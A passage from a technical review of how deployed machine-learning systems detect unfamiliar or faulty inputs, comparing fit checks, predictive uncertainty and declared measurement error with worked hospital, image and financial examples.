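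In one record from Adult, DAGnosis flagged a woman's country of birth, Peru, which the graph linked to her occupation. All the women in the training data who worked as machine operators or inspectors were from the United States, because the researchers had included only women with high incomes. There was no reason to think "Peru" was wrong. As with the hospital's dialysis patient, the record was unlike the training data, and correcting the flagged value would have introduced an error.

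### Checking combinations of features

A more recent method gives up the direct link between a check and a single recorded feature. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *uLEAD-TabPFN*, first convert the features into new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals, and choose the weights so that the new features predict one another well. TabPFN then predicts each new feature from the rest. A small network estimates how much the feature normally varies around its prediction, and the record's score is:

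score = average over new features of (value − prediction)² / estimated variance

Dividing by the variance, like σ in Data-SUITE, makes a small deviation count for more where the feature is normally easy to predict. Unlike Data-SUITE and DAGnosis, the method has no conformal calibration, so its score has no guaranteed false-alarm rate.

On 57 datasets, the new method's average AUC-ROC was 0.808, almost the same as the 0.809 for nearest neighbours. The new method did better on records with more than 100 features, scoring 0.740 against 0.706 for nearest neighbours, but worse on those with 20 or fewer, scoring 0.855 against 0.895.

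The two approaches also find different anomalies. The Wilt dataset describes trees by five measurements from aerial or satellite images, and the task is to find the diseased ones. Most methods scored below 0.75 because diseased and healthy trees have similar measurements. The new method scored 0.975 because the diseased trees violate the relationships between the measurements.

A further experiment weakens the case for checking features as recorded. When Lu and colleagues left out the conversion and predicted each original feature from the others, the average score on datasets with up to 100 features fell from 0.832 to 0.720, compared with about 0.845 for nearest neighbours. However, many of the anomalies in these datasets belong to a rare class, like the diseased trees, and differ from ordinary records in several features at once. The datasets are therefore a poor test of feature-by-feature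 checks, which are most useful when one value in an otherwise ordinary record is wrong.

### Replacing a flagged value

Once a check has flagged a feature, software can treat its value as missing and fill it in. *CURED* (2026), a demonstration of data-cleaning methods, does this automatically. It trains a model for each column of a table to predict that column from all the others. If a recorded value is outside its conformal prediction set, the software replaces it with the model's best prediction. As with any single imputation, the downstream model then treats the new value as a measured one. The replacement would also erase the Peruvian woman's correct country of birth.

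Peng and colleagues extend the masking method for missing values to values that are present but suspect, so that the prediction interval reflects the repair. If the check flags a patient's creatinine, the hospital also hides creatinine in its calibration records, along with any other feature the check flags in those records. It then fills all the gaps in the same way before measuring the downstream model's errors.

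If the hospital aims for 90% coverage, one version of the method guarantees at least 80%, a weaker guarantee than usual. The other version can lose coverage when the check flags many correct values and the downstream model is sensitive to the replacements.

The approach depends on finding every wrong value. Peng and colleagues prove that if one remains, no interval of the form "forecast plus or minus a margin" can guarantee coverage for every model and every kind of error unless the margin can grow without limit. For example, the creatinine entry of 88.4 produced a forecast stay of 82.6 days when the forecast should have been 3.9. An interval around the wrong forecast would need a margin of almost 79 days to include the right one, and a larger mistake would need a larger margin.

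They suggest setting the thresholds low enough to catch every wrong value, even though this discards more correct ones. But for some errors, no sensible threshold on a single feature is low enough. Their simplest analysis assumes that the check judges each feature by its own value alone. A rule that flags anything more than 3 standard deviations from the average works this way, and it would accept the patient whose creatinine is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose urea is 1.5 below. To catch that conflict with separate limits, the hospital would have to flag every value at least 1.5 standard deviations from the average, which would include about 13% of correct creatinine results.

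## What checks on the input miss

A check on fit does not use the outcome, so it can accept a record that leads to a bad prediction and flag one that leads to a good prediction.

### Ordinary records with uncertain outcomes

Suppose a patient has a creatinine of 3.3 mg/dL and a urea consistent with it. The training data contain many such patients, so a fit score would not flag the input. But about half of those patients died, so the model predicts a 49% risk of death, which has almost the maximum entropy. The doctor can see that this case could go either way only from the predictive uncertainty.

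*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) compared a fit check with the highest class probability as ways to reject doubtful cases in models that use electrical recordings of the brain. On ordinary recordings, the fit check rejected 1.5%, and the model was right on 80.8% of the rest. Using the highest class probability rejected 11.9% and raised accuracy on the rest to 83.8%. When the researchers mixed in recordings distorted by resampling, the fit check gave the higher accuracy. It rejected about half of all recordings and kept accuracy at 80.7%, while using the highest class probability rejected 10.8% and accuracy dropped to 69.3%.

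High predictive uncertainty is also poor evidence that an input is unlike the training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examined photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, that show several objects. Classifiers trained on ImageNet were unusually uncertain about these photographs because more than one answer was right. Using uncertainty to distinguish them from photographs of unknown objects gave an AUC-ROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance.

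### Plausible values that are false

Suppose a clerk files another patient's blood results in the record of someone whose creatinine is really 4.0. The record now shows the other patient's creatinine of 1.0 and normal urea. Comparing the two values can reveal a single swapped tube, but it misses this error because both values come from the same person and agree. As with the swapped tubes, the model gives a risk of 11% instead of 65%, and its entropy is lower than it would be with the correct results.

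A better score computed from the same features would not help, because it would be the same for this record and for that of a healthy patient with the same recorded values.

In principle, the laboratory could include mix-ups in its stated measurement uncertainty. If one result in a thousand belonged to someone else and the average risk in the hospital were 20%, the patient's risk would be 0.999 × 10.9% + 0.001 × 20%, which still rounds to 10.9%. Every patient with a creatinine of 1.0 would get the same tiny correction, so it wouldn't show which result was misfiled.

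Finding the error requires information from outside the record, such as a repeat test or an earlier result. If the hospital added yesterday's creatinine as a feature, a fit check could flag an overnight drop from 4.0 to 1.0 as an unusual combination of values.

### When the relation between input and outcome changes

Suppose the hospital introduces a better treatment, and the death rate among patients with a creatinine of 4.0 falls from 65% to 40%. The same kinds of patients arrive with the same blood values, so their records fit the training data as well as before. The model still predicts 65%, with the same entropy. Multiplying p(x | D) by p(y | x, D), as Aldomà and colleagues propose, would not reveal the change either, because the hospital estimated both factors from old records.

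The hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes to find the change. Among 10 patients with a predicted risk of 65%, it would expect 6.5 deaths, give or take 1.5, so about four deaths could easily be due to chance. Among 100 such patients, it would expect 65 deaths, give or take 5. About 40 deaths would then be clear evidence of the change, but the model would already have given 100 patients the wrong risk.

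Gruber and colleagues treat unknown changes in the world after training as a separate source of uncertainty. They also warn that well-calibrated predictions require extreme care if the process that produces the data changes between training and use.

### Needless alarms

A record can also be unusual in a way that hardly matters to the prediction. Suppose the hospital records how far away each patient lives, and a tourist arrives from 9,000 km away. The model gives this feature almost no weight, so it barely changes the tourist's predicted risk. But a score such as the Mahalanobis distance doesn't depend on how the model uses each feature, so it flags the record.

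The alarm is unnecessary if the tourist is otherwise like the other patients. But the tourist may differ from them in other ways, even if the model's prediction doesn't depend on distance. For example, the tourist may have had different treatment at home that isn't in the record.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches the model's errors, not by whether it catches unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a neural network classified 93.7% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when they doubled the brightness and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. They point out that no particular level of brightness separates familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones.

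These figures show that even a perfect detector of brightened photographs can be poor at identifying the network's errors. Given 1,000 original photographs and 1,000 with doubled brightness, it would flag all the brightened ones, although the network would classify 804 of them correctly. It would also let through all the originals, including 63 that the network gets wrong. About four in five of its alarms would be needless, and it would miss about a quarter of the errors. At quadrupled brightness, 621 of its 1,000 alarms would be justified.

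### Why density misleads for images

Density can rank foreign images as more familiar than the training data, even though it seems to be the natural measure of fit because it estimates p(x | D) directly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found this with Glow, a type of model called a normalizing flow. A flow converts an image, through reversible steps, into numbers that should follow a bell curve, which lets it calculate an exact density for any image.

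A Glow model trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assigned higher density to house numbers from SVHN, which it had never received, than to new CIFAR-10 photographs. Density was measured in bits per dimension, the average number of bits needed to encode each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, and a lower figure means a higher density. The house numbers needed 2.389 bits per dimension, while the new CIFAR-10 photographs needed 3.464. The difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so the model assigned a typical house number about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical animal or vehicle.

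Two other kinds of generative model, when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, also gave house numbers a higher density than the photographs, but a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs a higher density.

One explanation is that the point of highest density can be very untypical. For the earlier record with 50 independent features, the squared Mahalanobis distance averages 50. The density is highest when every feature is exactly average and the squared distance is 0, but only about one correct record in 1,000 has a squared distance below 25. If faulty software replaced a patient's whole record with averages, a density check would rate it as the most normal record possible.

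*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore proposes checking whether an input's density is close to the usual value, so that a density can be too high as well as too low. This detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. Li and colleagues object that whether an input is typical depends on which quantity one checks. The all-average record is at a very untypical distance from the centre, but its standardised features average 0, which is typical.

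A second explanation is that simple images get high densities. Aldomà and colleagues report that Serrà and colleagues found that generative models gave lower densities to more complex images. Pictures of house numbers are mostly smooth, while photographs of animals contain a lot of detail. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes the failure as most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the foreign ones.

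*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) explains this with an identity. Let P be the distribution of familiar inputs, Q that of foreign inputs, and M the model's distribution:

average log density of familiar inputs − average log density of foreign inputs = KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

H is entropy, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much one distribution differs from another. If M fits the training data perfectly, KL(P‖M) is zero. The right-hand side is still negative if the foreign inputs vary so much less than the familiar ones that their entropy is lower by more than KL(Q‖M). Even a perfect model then gives foreign inputs a higher density on average than familiar ones.

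For example, suppose familiar features follow independent bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, and foreign ones have the same averages but a standard deviation of 0.8. A perfect density model of the familiar inputs gives foreign ones, on average, 0.18 nats more log density per feature. Its AUC-ROC is 0.43 with one feature, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.25 with ten. With 3,072 features it is practically zero, which means that foreign inputs almost always receive a higher density than familiar ones.

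A third explanation is that much of an image's density comes from low-level background patterns, such as how similar neighbouring pixels are, which reveal little about what the image shows. Ren and colleagues divide this density by the density from a second model of the background, so that the shared patterns largely cancel out.

### What recent work has changed

Detectors for images have improved, mostly by using more than density. In *DUO*, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026) used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. They trained on each of four image collections in turn and treated the other three as foreign. The average AUC-ROC over the 12 pairs was 0.584 for density alone, 0.817 for an earlier method based on reconstruction error, and 0.897 for their method.

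Reconstruction error can rank foreign inputs as more familiar than inputs like the training data. Suppose every training value is either −1 or +1. Heavy noise makes the two hard to distinguish, so the model's best estimate is close to 0. It therefore reconstructs a foreign value of 0 almost perfectly but is off by about 1 on the familiar values.

The method also measures how strongly the network's internal values change when the input changes slightly. In the example, this sensitivity is greatest around 0, where a small change most affects which of the two answers seems likelier. For a model trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC-ROC for detecting house numbers was 0.986, compared with 0.545 for density.

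The method still failed on one pair of datasets. When trained on CIFAR-100, which has images of 100 kinds of objects, it detected photographs of faces with an AUC-ROC of only 0.544. An older method scored 0.887 on that pair but 0.328 when the training images were house numbers and the foreign images were faces. A hospital that doesn't know what foreign images to expect can't know which result applies to it.

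Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, add random noise to each image before calculating its density, and add more noise the less the image resembles the training images. Foreign images then get lower densities, as they should. But the method worked about as well when Kim and Yoon discarded the image and gave the density model only the noise. This suggests that the method's success comes mostly from the comparison with training images and very little from the density model.

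Density checks work much better on tables of numbers. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested the density from a simple flow on 47 datasets. Its AUC-ROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset and averaged 0.858, compared with 0.836 for the best of the 13 other methods.

One possible explanation for why density works better as a score on tables than on images is that tables have fewer features, which are also less strongly correlated than neighbouring pixels. An experiment with images supports the first part of this explanation. Reducing the images from 1,024 components to 30 raised the AUC-ROC of a model trained on CIFAR-100 for detecting house numbers from 0.084 to 0.349. That is still worse than guessing, so the number of dimensions can't be the whole cause. Density is a reasonable score for a hospital's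 few dozen laboratory values, but it isn't enough by itself for X-rays.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that these failures arise partly because the methods measure the wrong quantity. A detector should estimate how likely it is that an input comes from a different distribution. Methods based on predictive uncertainty instead measure how uncertain a classifier is about which of its known classes to choose. Methods based on a classifier's internal features measure how unusual an input's features are, but the classifier learned only the features it needed to separate its own classes.

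In one test, a network trained to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks was given images of dogs. Training had not required the network to learn how dogs differ from cats, so the two produced almost the same internal features. Using the Mahalanobis distance between features to detect the dogs gave an AUC-ROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

Larger networks have the same problem to a lesser degree. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on three sets of foreign images. A check based on the highest class probability, with its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, also accepted 66.5% of the foreign ones on average. They also trained classifiers on the features of both familiar and foreign images to find the best result that any method using those features could achieve. Even with the largest network, the AUC-ROC of these classifiers was more than five percentage points below perfect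 on one difficult set.

Density models don't escape the criticism, because p(x | D) describes only the familiar inputs. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is foreign depend on a ratio:

odds that x is foreign = (p(x | foreign) / p(x | familiar)) × prior odds

The ratio's numerator requires an assumption about what foreign inputs look like. Density also depends on the scale of measurement, while the ratio does not. Suppose a creatinine of 1.0 has three times the density of a creatinine of 4.0. If the hospital records the logarithm instead, each density is multiplied by the creatinine value, which reverses the ranking of the same patients and makes 4.0 denser than 1.0 by four to three.

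Guérin and colleagues gave the best reply three years earlier. A hospital needs to know whether a prediction is wrong, not which distribution the patient came from. A score can help with this even if it determines neither exactly, and the hospital can measure how well it detects wrong predictions on cases with known outcomes. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts this position for vision systems that help aircraft land. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) instead recommends assessing how well a system detects foreign inputs and predicts errors together.

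*Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) applies the idea to networks that solve physics problems. It estimates the joint likelihood of an input and the network's prediction, then compares this likelihood with the actual error. In one example, a wave with a parameter value absent from training, the likelihood was low and the prediction was inaccurate.

The reply works well for brightened photographs and distant tourists, which can be unfamiliar without causing errors. It is weaker for new classes. A network trained only on cats, aeroplanes and trucks gets every dog wrong, so a monitor that catches its errors must also detect that the dog belongs to a new class. We can't tell from past cases how well the monitor will do this for kinds of input that no one has collected.

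Some published failures also come from badly built tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark that counted one of the training classes as foreign. Correcting the error raised a detector's AUC-ROC from 0.326 to 0.911. The paper nevertheless presents its finding as complementing the argument of Li and colleagues, whose experiments used clean benchmarks.

### How many alarms are real

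Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if bad inputs are rare. Suppose 1% of 10,000 records are bad, and a check detects 95% of the bad records but also flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 95 of the 100 bad records and 495 of the 9,900 good ones. The share of alarms that are real is:

95 / (95 + 495) = 16%

Staff who investigate the alarms would find nothing wrong in five out of six, and might start to ignore them. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to just under 1%. The AUC-ROC doesn't reveal this problem, because it compares one bad record with one good one at a time, regardless of how rare bad records are.

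The check is still informative, because only about one in 1,900 of the records it accepts is bad, compared with one in 100 before the check. The share of alarms that are real depends on how common bad records are. If a faulty software update corrupted a tenth of all records, 68% of the same check's alarms would be real.

A detection rate of 95% may be optimistic. If a fifth of the bad records contain plausible false values, which the check flags no more often than correct ones, it can detect at most 81% of all bad records. Li and colleagues measured a detection rate of 33.5% at 5% false alarms for the highest class probability. At that rate, only 6% of alarms would be for bad records.

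### Which signal responds to which fault

The table at the end of this section compares three signals: predictive uncertainty, fit with the training data, and declared measurement uncertainty (the error a laboratory or manufacturer states for its instrument). The table describes what usually happens with a single record.

A unit error such as the creatinine entry of 88.4 usually lies far outside the training data, so a fit check detects it unless past records contain the same mistake. Predictive uncertainty usually doesn't rise, because most classifiers saturate at extreme values. The blood test's declared error doesn't change either, because it covers the analyser, not the software that transferred the result.

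A false but plausible input value looks like a correct one, so neither predictive uncertainty nor a measure of fit reveals the error. The stated measurement error covers only ordinary scatter around the true value, so it doesn't account for a result that came from the wrong patient.

When a sensor becomes noisier, the model's predictive uncertainty for a given reading stays the same. Checking whether a single reading falls within the usual range is a weak test for the added noise. In the earlier example, where the sensor's noise variance rose from 1 to 4, the share of readings outside the usual 95% range would rise only from 5% to 12%. The declared measurement uncertainty reflects the change directly, but only if someone tests the sensor again and updates the figure.

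For a new patient group, both predictive uncertainty and fit depend on how the group differs. In the intensive-care experiments, both kinds of score flagged newborns but missed most other groups. An accurate blood test is still accurate for new patients, so the declared error usually stays the same. If an instrument works less well for the group, as pulse oximeters do for some patients, a single declared error for everyone would not show the difference.

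An ambiguous case is recorded correctly and resembles the training data, so only predictive uncertainty rises. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, checks for measurement error and unfamiliar inputs miss it because the instruments and inputs are the same as before. Predictive uncertainty doesn't rise either, because the model still reflects the old outcomes.

| Fault | Predictive uncertainty | Fit with the training data | Declared measurement uncertainty |
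|---|---|---|---|
| Unit error | No | Yes | No |
| Plausible false value | No | No | No |
| Noisier sensor | No | Weakly | Yes, if updated |
| New patient group | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Ambiguous case | Yes | No | No |
| Changed relation | No | No | No |

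## Using both signals in a deployed system

A deployed system needs several checks because no single one covers every fault, and they should run in an order that lets each rely on the earlier ones. Each alarm also needs its own response. For example, repeating a blood test doesn't help when a patient's prognosis is unpredictable, and a creatinine value in the wrong unit won't be fixed by a second doctor's opinion.

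### One record from arrival to action

Suppose a patient arrives from another hospital with a recorded creatinine of 177. The software first checks the unit. The label reads µmol/L, so the software divides by 88.4 and enters 2.0 mg/dL. If the label were missing, staff should ask the other hospital instead of guessing the unit from the number. A glucose of 30, for example, is dangerously low in mg/dL and dangerously high in mmol/L.

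The range check then tests whether a living patient could have this value. Its limits should be wide, say 0.1 to 40 mg/dL, because some patients on dialysis do have a creatinine of 12. The freshness check compares the sample's age, two hours, with a 24-hour limit. A result from last month could be accurate and typical, so no later check would reveal that it is out of date.

These checks come first because they take almost no computation and point directly to the cause. A fit score would also flag a creatinine of 177 mg/dL, but it would show only that the record is unusual.

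The next step is to check whether the patient's values fit the training data. Creatinine is 1.5 standard deviations above average and urea is 1.2. Given their correlation of 0.9, urea should be between 0.50 and 2.20 standard deviations above average, so the two values agree. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 2.4, below the limit of 6.0.

The system then accounts for the known error in the blood test. As in the first example of measurement error, a reading of 2.0 suggests a true value of 1.8, give or take 0.27. If the hospital's formula holds for true creatinine, the risk of death is about 20%, with a 95% range from 14% to 29%. Suppose doctors monitor patients more closely when the risk exceeds 20%, which happens above a creatinine of 1.79. There is a 51% chance that the patient's true value is above 1.79.

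Predictive entropy is 0.73 bits, and the five models with different coefficients give risks from 15% to 27%. So the limited training data and the blood test both make the decision uncertain. Collecting more training records would take months, while a second blood test takes about an hour. If the second test gives 1.4, the best estimate of the true value falls to 1.6, and the chance that it is above the limit falls to 20%. The doctor can then reasonably keep to ordinary monitoring.

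### Matching alarms to remedies

The table gives a response to each alarm, and a second one in case the first does not settle the matter.

| Alarm | First response | If that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible value, unclear unit or old result | Correct the record at its source, or measure again | Decline to predict |
| Two features that conflict | Repeat both tests | Treat the patient as unfamiliar |
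| Correct record unlike the training data | Refer to a doctor without a prediction | Collect records and outcomes of similar patients |
| Measurement error that could change the decision | Measure again | Give the doctor the range of risks |
| Nearly even odds on an ordinary, accurate record | Refer to a doctor | Look for useful features that the model lacks |
| Models that disagree about an ordinary record | Refer to a doctor | Collect more training data |

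When bad records are rare, most alarms are false, so the first response to an alarm should take little effort. Withholding every flagged prediction would deprive many patients of useful predictions. The table omits changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes because only comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal them.

### Ambiguous and unfamiliar cases

Researchers call the decision to withhold a prediction "rejection" and have studied it since at least 1970. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) defines ambiguity rejection as withholding a prediction where the right answer is unclear, and novelty rejection as withholding it where there was little or no training data.

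A common rule rejects a case if its highest class probability is below a threshold. With a threshold of 90%, the rule rejects the patient with a 49% risk of death but accepts the dialysis patient, whose predicted risk is 99.96%. Raising the threshold enough to reject the dialysis patient would also reject many ordinary patients. The hospital therefore needs a separate threshold on fit.

The distinction also affects who should take over. An experienced doctor may know how dialysis patients usually do, even though the model has no records of them. A doctor who has only the ambiguous patient's blood values may be no more certain than the model. Referring that patient is useful if the doctor can examine them or consider facts missing from the record.

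### Model fit, data quality and scope

Software engineers have organised these problems by the way a deployed system can check for them. Kläs (2018), in *Towards Identifying and Managing Sources of Uncertainty*, summarises a scheme by Kläs and Vollmer with three sources of uncertainty:

- Model fit is the error that remains when people use the model in the intended setting on good data.
- Data quality covers the additional error from poor inputs, such as a blurred camera image.
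- Scope compliance is the likelihood that people are using the model in the setting for which they built and tested it.

For example, a system that recognises German traffic signs is out of scope on American roads. It can also become out of scope in Germany over time, as the signs change. In 2017, Germany introduced, changed or withdrew more than 40 traffic signs.

Dividing uncertainty into model fit, data quality and scope does not match the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but it is easier to act on. Engineers can measure model fit on clean test data, data quality by testing on degraded inputs, and scope by monitoring variables such as location and date. They can then use novelty detection to look for departures from the scope that no one anticipated.

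Kläs also gives a reason to estimate uncertainty outside the model. Training may discard information that doesn't help a network identify the object in an image, such as the image's low resolution, even though that information would help predict whether the network's answer is wrong.

Uncertainty wrappers, described in *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022), put this idea into practice without changing the model they surround. One component measures the quality of the input, for example with a rain sensor. A decision tree uses these measurements to group past cases with similar error rates. Engineers estimate each group's error rate from separate data and report an upper limit at a chosen confidence level. Another component estimates the chance that the case is out of scope.

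Suppose the hospital's tree puts patients whose blood waited more than six hours for analysis in one group. If the model was wrong about 20 of 200 such patients, the observed error rate is 10%, and the upper limit at 95% confidence is 14%. With 2 errors in 20 patients, the observed rate is the same but the limit is 28%. If there is also a 5% chance that the patient is out of scope, and the hospital counts every out-of-scope prediction as wrong, the first group's total becomes:

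1 − (1 − 0.14) × (1 − 0.05) = 18%

*Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain* (2023), which applies the method to numeric medical data, points out that the quality and scope factors can include information the model never receives. For example, a hospital could use the age of a sample as a factor without retraining its model.

The groups have sharp boundaries, however, so a pedestrian 14.9 metres from a car may be assigned a much lower error rate than one 15.1 metres away. Gerber and colleagues tried five smoother replacements for the tree on simulated driving images. Random forests were the most promising, but all five were harder to interpret and took more computation than the tree.

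Scope is harder to measure when no simple fact such as location defines it. The research institute Fraunhofer IESE describes a method that compares batches of inputs with reference data and fits a curve relating the distance between the two to the model's loss of accuracy. The demonstration used 1,500 batches of 50 samples each. A hospital could use such a curve to detect that its patient population is changing, but not that one patient is unusual. Fitting the curve also requires past batches with known outcomes that cover the kinds of change that will occur later.

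*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from an engineering analysis of what could go wrong in automated parking. It combines the critical operating conditions with data and model uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilistic dependencies. The network gives an expected performance and a variance for the current conditions.

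### When one combined score is useful

The wrapper's 18% figure shows how far to trust the prediction, but not what to do about the uncertainty. A patient who is certainly in scope, but whose sample belongs to a group with an 18% error rate, gets the same figure. A new sample might resolve the uncertainty about that patient, but it wouldn't bring an out-of-scope patient into scope. The system should therefore keep the separate values even if it also calculates a total.

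A total is useful when staff can review only a fixed number of cases and need to rank them. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, the model makes the following errors:

| Patients | Number | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary record, confident prediction | 800 | 16 |
| Ordinary record, uncertain prediction | 100 | 30 |
| Unfamiliar record, confident prediction | 50 | 10 |
| Unfamiliar record, uncertain prediction | 50 | 20 |

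If staff can review 200 cases and choose them by predictive uncertainty alone, they review the 150 uncertain predictions and 50 of the confident ones, and find about 52 of the 76 errors. A score that also accounts for how familiar each record is can rank the 50 confident predictions on unfamiliar records right after the uncertain ones, and staff then find 60 errors. For the same reason, multiplying the model's probability by the true density of the input gave the best ranking in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiment, although no deployed system has the true density.

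Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, test a practical version for image classifiers, called CANARY. It uses the values in a network's last internal layer, just before the class scores. CANARY uses PCA to remove the 512 directions in which these values vary most, because those directions mostly separate the classes, which the class probabilities already reflect. It then measures the distance from what remains to the hundredth nearest correctly classified training image of the predicted class, processed the same way.

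Next, it converts the distance and the highest class probability into percentiles among correctly classified validation images. The score is:

score = w × ln(confidence percentile) + (1 − w) × ln(typicality percentile)

Shin and Kim choose the weight w using ordinary images, without examples of the shifts the network will face later. In their tests, w ranged from 0.95 for networks whose confidence already ranked errors well to 0.70 for a weaker one. For example, an image might have median confidence but be less typical than 99% of correctly classified images. Its low typicality hardly matters when w is 0.95, because it gets the same score as an image at the 41st percentile on both measures, but when w is 0.70 it gets the same score as one at the 15th.

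The tests covered five networks, each on 77 sets of shifted images, including artificially damaged images, difficult natural photographs, and drawings and other renditions of objects. CANARY ranked errors at least as well as the highest class probability did in 382 of the 385 cases, and was very slightly worse in the other three. The table gives the average AUC-ROC for ranking right answers above wrong ones for three of the networks.

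| Network | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance | CANARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.854 | 0.423 | 0.855 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.853 | 0.807 | 0.858 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.832 | 0.776 | 0.841 |

Adding fit to confidence was safe in these tests, but the average gain was less than one percentage point. Fit alone did worse than confidence on all three networks, and worse than guessing on ViT-B/16. The 382 cases are also weaker evidence than 382 independent tests would be, because most of them are different kinds of damage to the same photographs.

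CANARY can't detect an image that looks typical of the wrong class, the image equivalent of a false but plausible blood value. Shin and Kim leave medical images, deliberate manipulation and per-pixel predictions to future work.

### Monitoring without known outcomes

A deployed system usually has to assess its predictions before anyone knows the outcomes. For this purpose, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, propose a "competence monitor" that combines three signals: how easily a classifier can tell new inputs from old ones, how much the features that drive the predictions have changed, and predictive uncertainty.

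One test used 30,066 messages from Telegram channels reporting on the war in Ukraine. A logistic regression trained on messages from January 2026 predicted which later messages people would forward most. When it answered only the 70% of cases with the lowest estimated risk, its error rate fell from 0.29 to 0.23, and answering only 50% lowered it to 0.19. On Reddit posts about climate, answering 70% reduced the error rate from 0.32 to 0.27.

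These improvements probably did not come from combining signals. The supplement labels the monitor's values as the average of one minus the highest class probability, which is predictive uncertainty alone. The other two signals, as the paper defines them, each give one number for a whole month or year, so they couldn't help decide which messages within that period to answer.

The monitor also missed much of the deterioration on Telegram. From March to May, the error rate rose from 0.275 to 0.346 while the monitor's value fell slightly, from 0.247 to 0.242. The rank correlation between the two was 0.60 over five months, and one at least that high would arise by chance about one time in six. On Reddit it was 0.90, also over only five periods. The researchers had removed the middle third of messages by forwarding rate, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform on borderline cases,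 which a real system can't remove in advance.

Another experiment in the paper better supports using both signals. Each system had two sources of information, such as the text of a Reddit post and data about its author, with a separate model for each. The researchers distorted one source and compared ways of combining the two predictions. When they distorted the text, weighting each model by its confidence gave an error rate of 0.45, the same as a simple average. Reducing a model's weight when its inputs had drifted from the training data gave an error rate of 0.31.

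On undistorted data, the method raised the error rate on Reddit from 0.227 to 0.254, although the paper's text describes it as having no downside in clean conditions. It also failed on a Ukrainian news channel when the text was distorted, because the other source was too weak to compensate. The distortions were large shifts in scale with added noise, so the experiment did not test plausible false values.

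### A service tested with injected faults

Zhong and Wu (2026), in *Reliability-Aware ETF Tail-Risk Monitoring*, built a service that keeps input quality and uncertainty separate for longer. It estimates a next-day loss limit for each of six exchange-traded funds, which are investment funds that trade like shares. A fund's return should fall below its limit, which Zhong and Wu call a breach, on 5% of days.

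The quality score combines checks for missing values, inconsistent prices (such as a daily high below the daily low), sudden jumps in returns or trading volume, and prices that have stopped changing. An uncertainty score combines disagreement among five models, the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and the recent rate of breaches. When either score rises, the service makes its loss limit more cautious. It also issues a green, orange or red alert.

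On 4,501 forecasts from 2023 to 2025, these precautions reduced the breach rate from 5.80% to 4.35%. Requiring the limit to be at least as conservative as a limit estimated from the past 63 days reduced the rate to 4.64% by itself.

Zhong and Wu then injected faults into each input row with a probability of 15%, by removing values, freezing prices or making them inconsistent. The breach rate was 4.24% for the full service and 4.44% when the quality score could not affect the limits or alerts, a difference of about 9 forecasts. Both rates are already below the 5% target, and any rule that makes limits more cautious will reduce breaches.

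The faults hardly affected the underlying model, whose breach rate was 5.80% without them and 5.78% with them. The quality checks therefore had little damage to prevent, and the test doesn't show how they would perform against errors that seriously distort a forecast. The authors also note that they tested few funds and did not examine how the results depend on their chosen weights and thresholds.

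The weights in the quality score can hide a serious fault. Missing values contribute at most 0.30 to the score, so four missing values out of the six essential ones add 0.20. The quality state can therefore stay green, because its limit is 0.25. A rule based directly on missing values would prevent normal prices or volumes from offsetting them.

### Showing uncertainty to people

An alarm helps only if it leads the person who receives it to a better decision. *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied how to present measurement uncertainty in explanations. Participants accepted or rejected wines with the help of a model that scored quality from chemical measurements. The explanation showed how much each measurement raised or lowered the score.

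One version added a range to each contribution to show the measurement's uncertainty. Another reduced the contributions of uncertain measurements, such as an alcohol reading that contributed +1.3 points instead of +2.5, and shifted weight to other measurements. A third did both.

The analysis covered 131 people recruited online. Those who saw the ranges took 18.3 seconds per wine, against 15.3 with the ordinary explanation, and did not make more correct decisions. Suppression raised their average trust from 1.35 to 1.92, on a scale where 1 means "slightly agree" and 2 means "agree". It is unclear whether suppression led to more correct decisions, since the paper reports an increase from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15 in one place and no significant difference in another.

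In interviews, some people used the ranges to consider the worst case. One used a range to adjust the score towards what she already believed.

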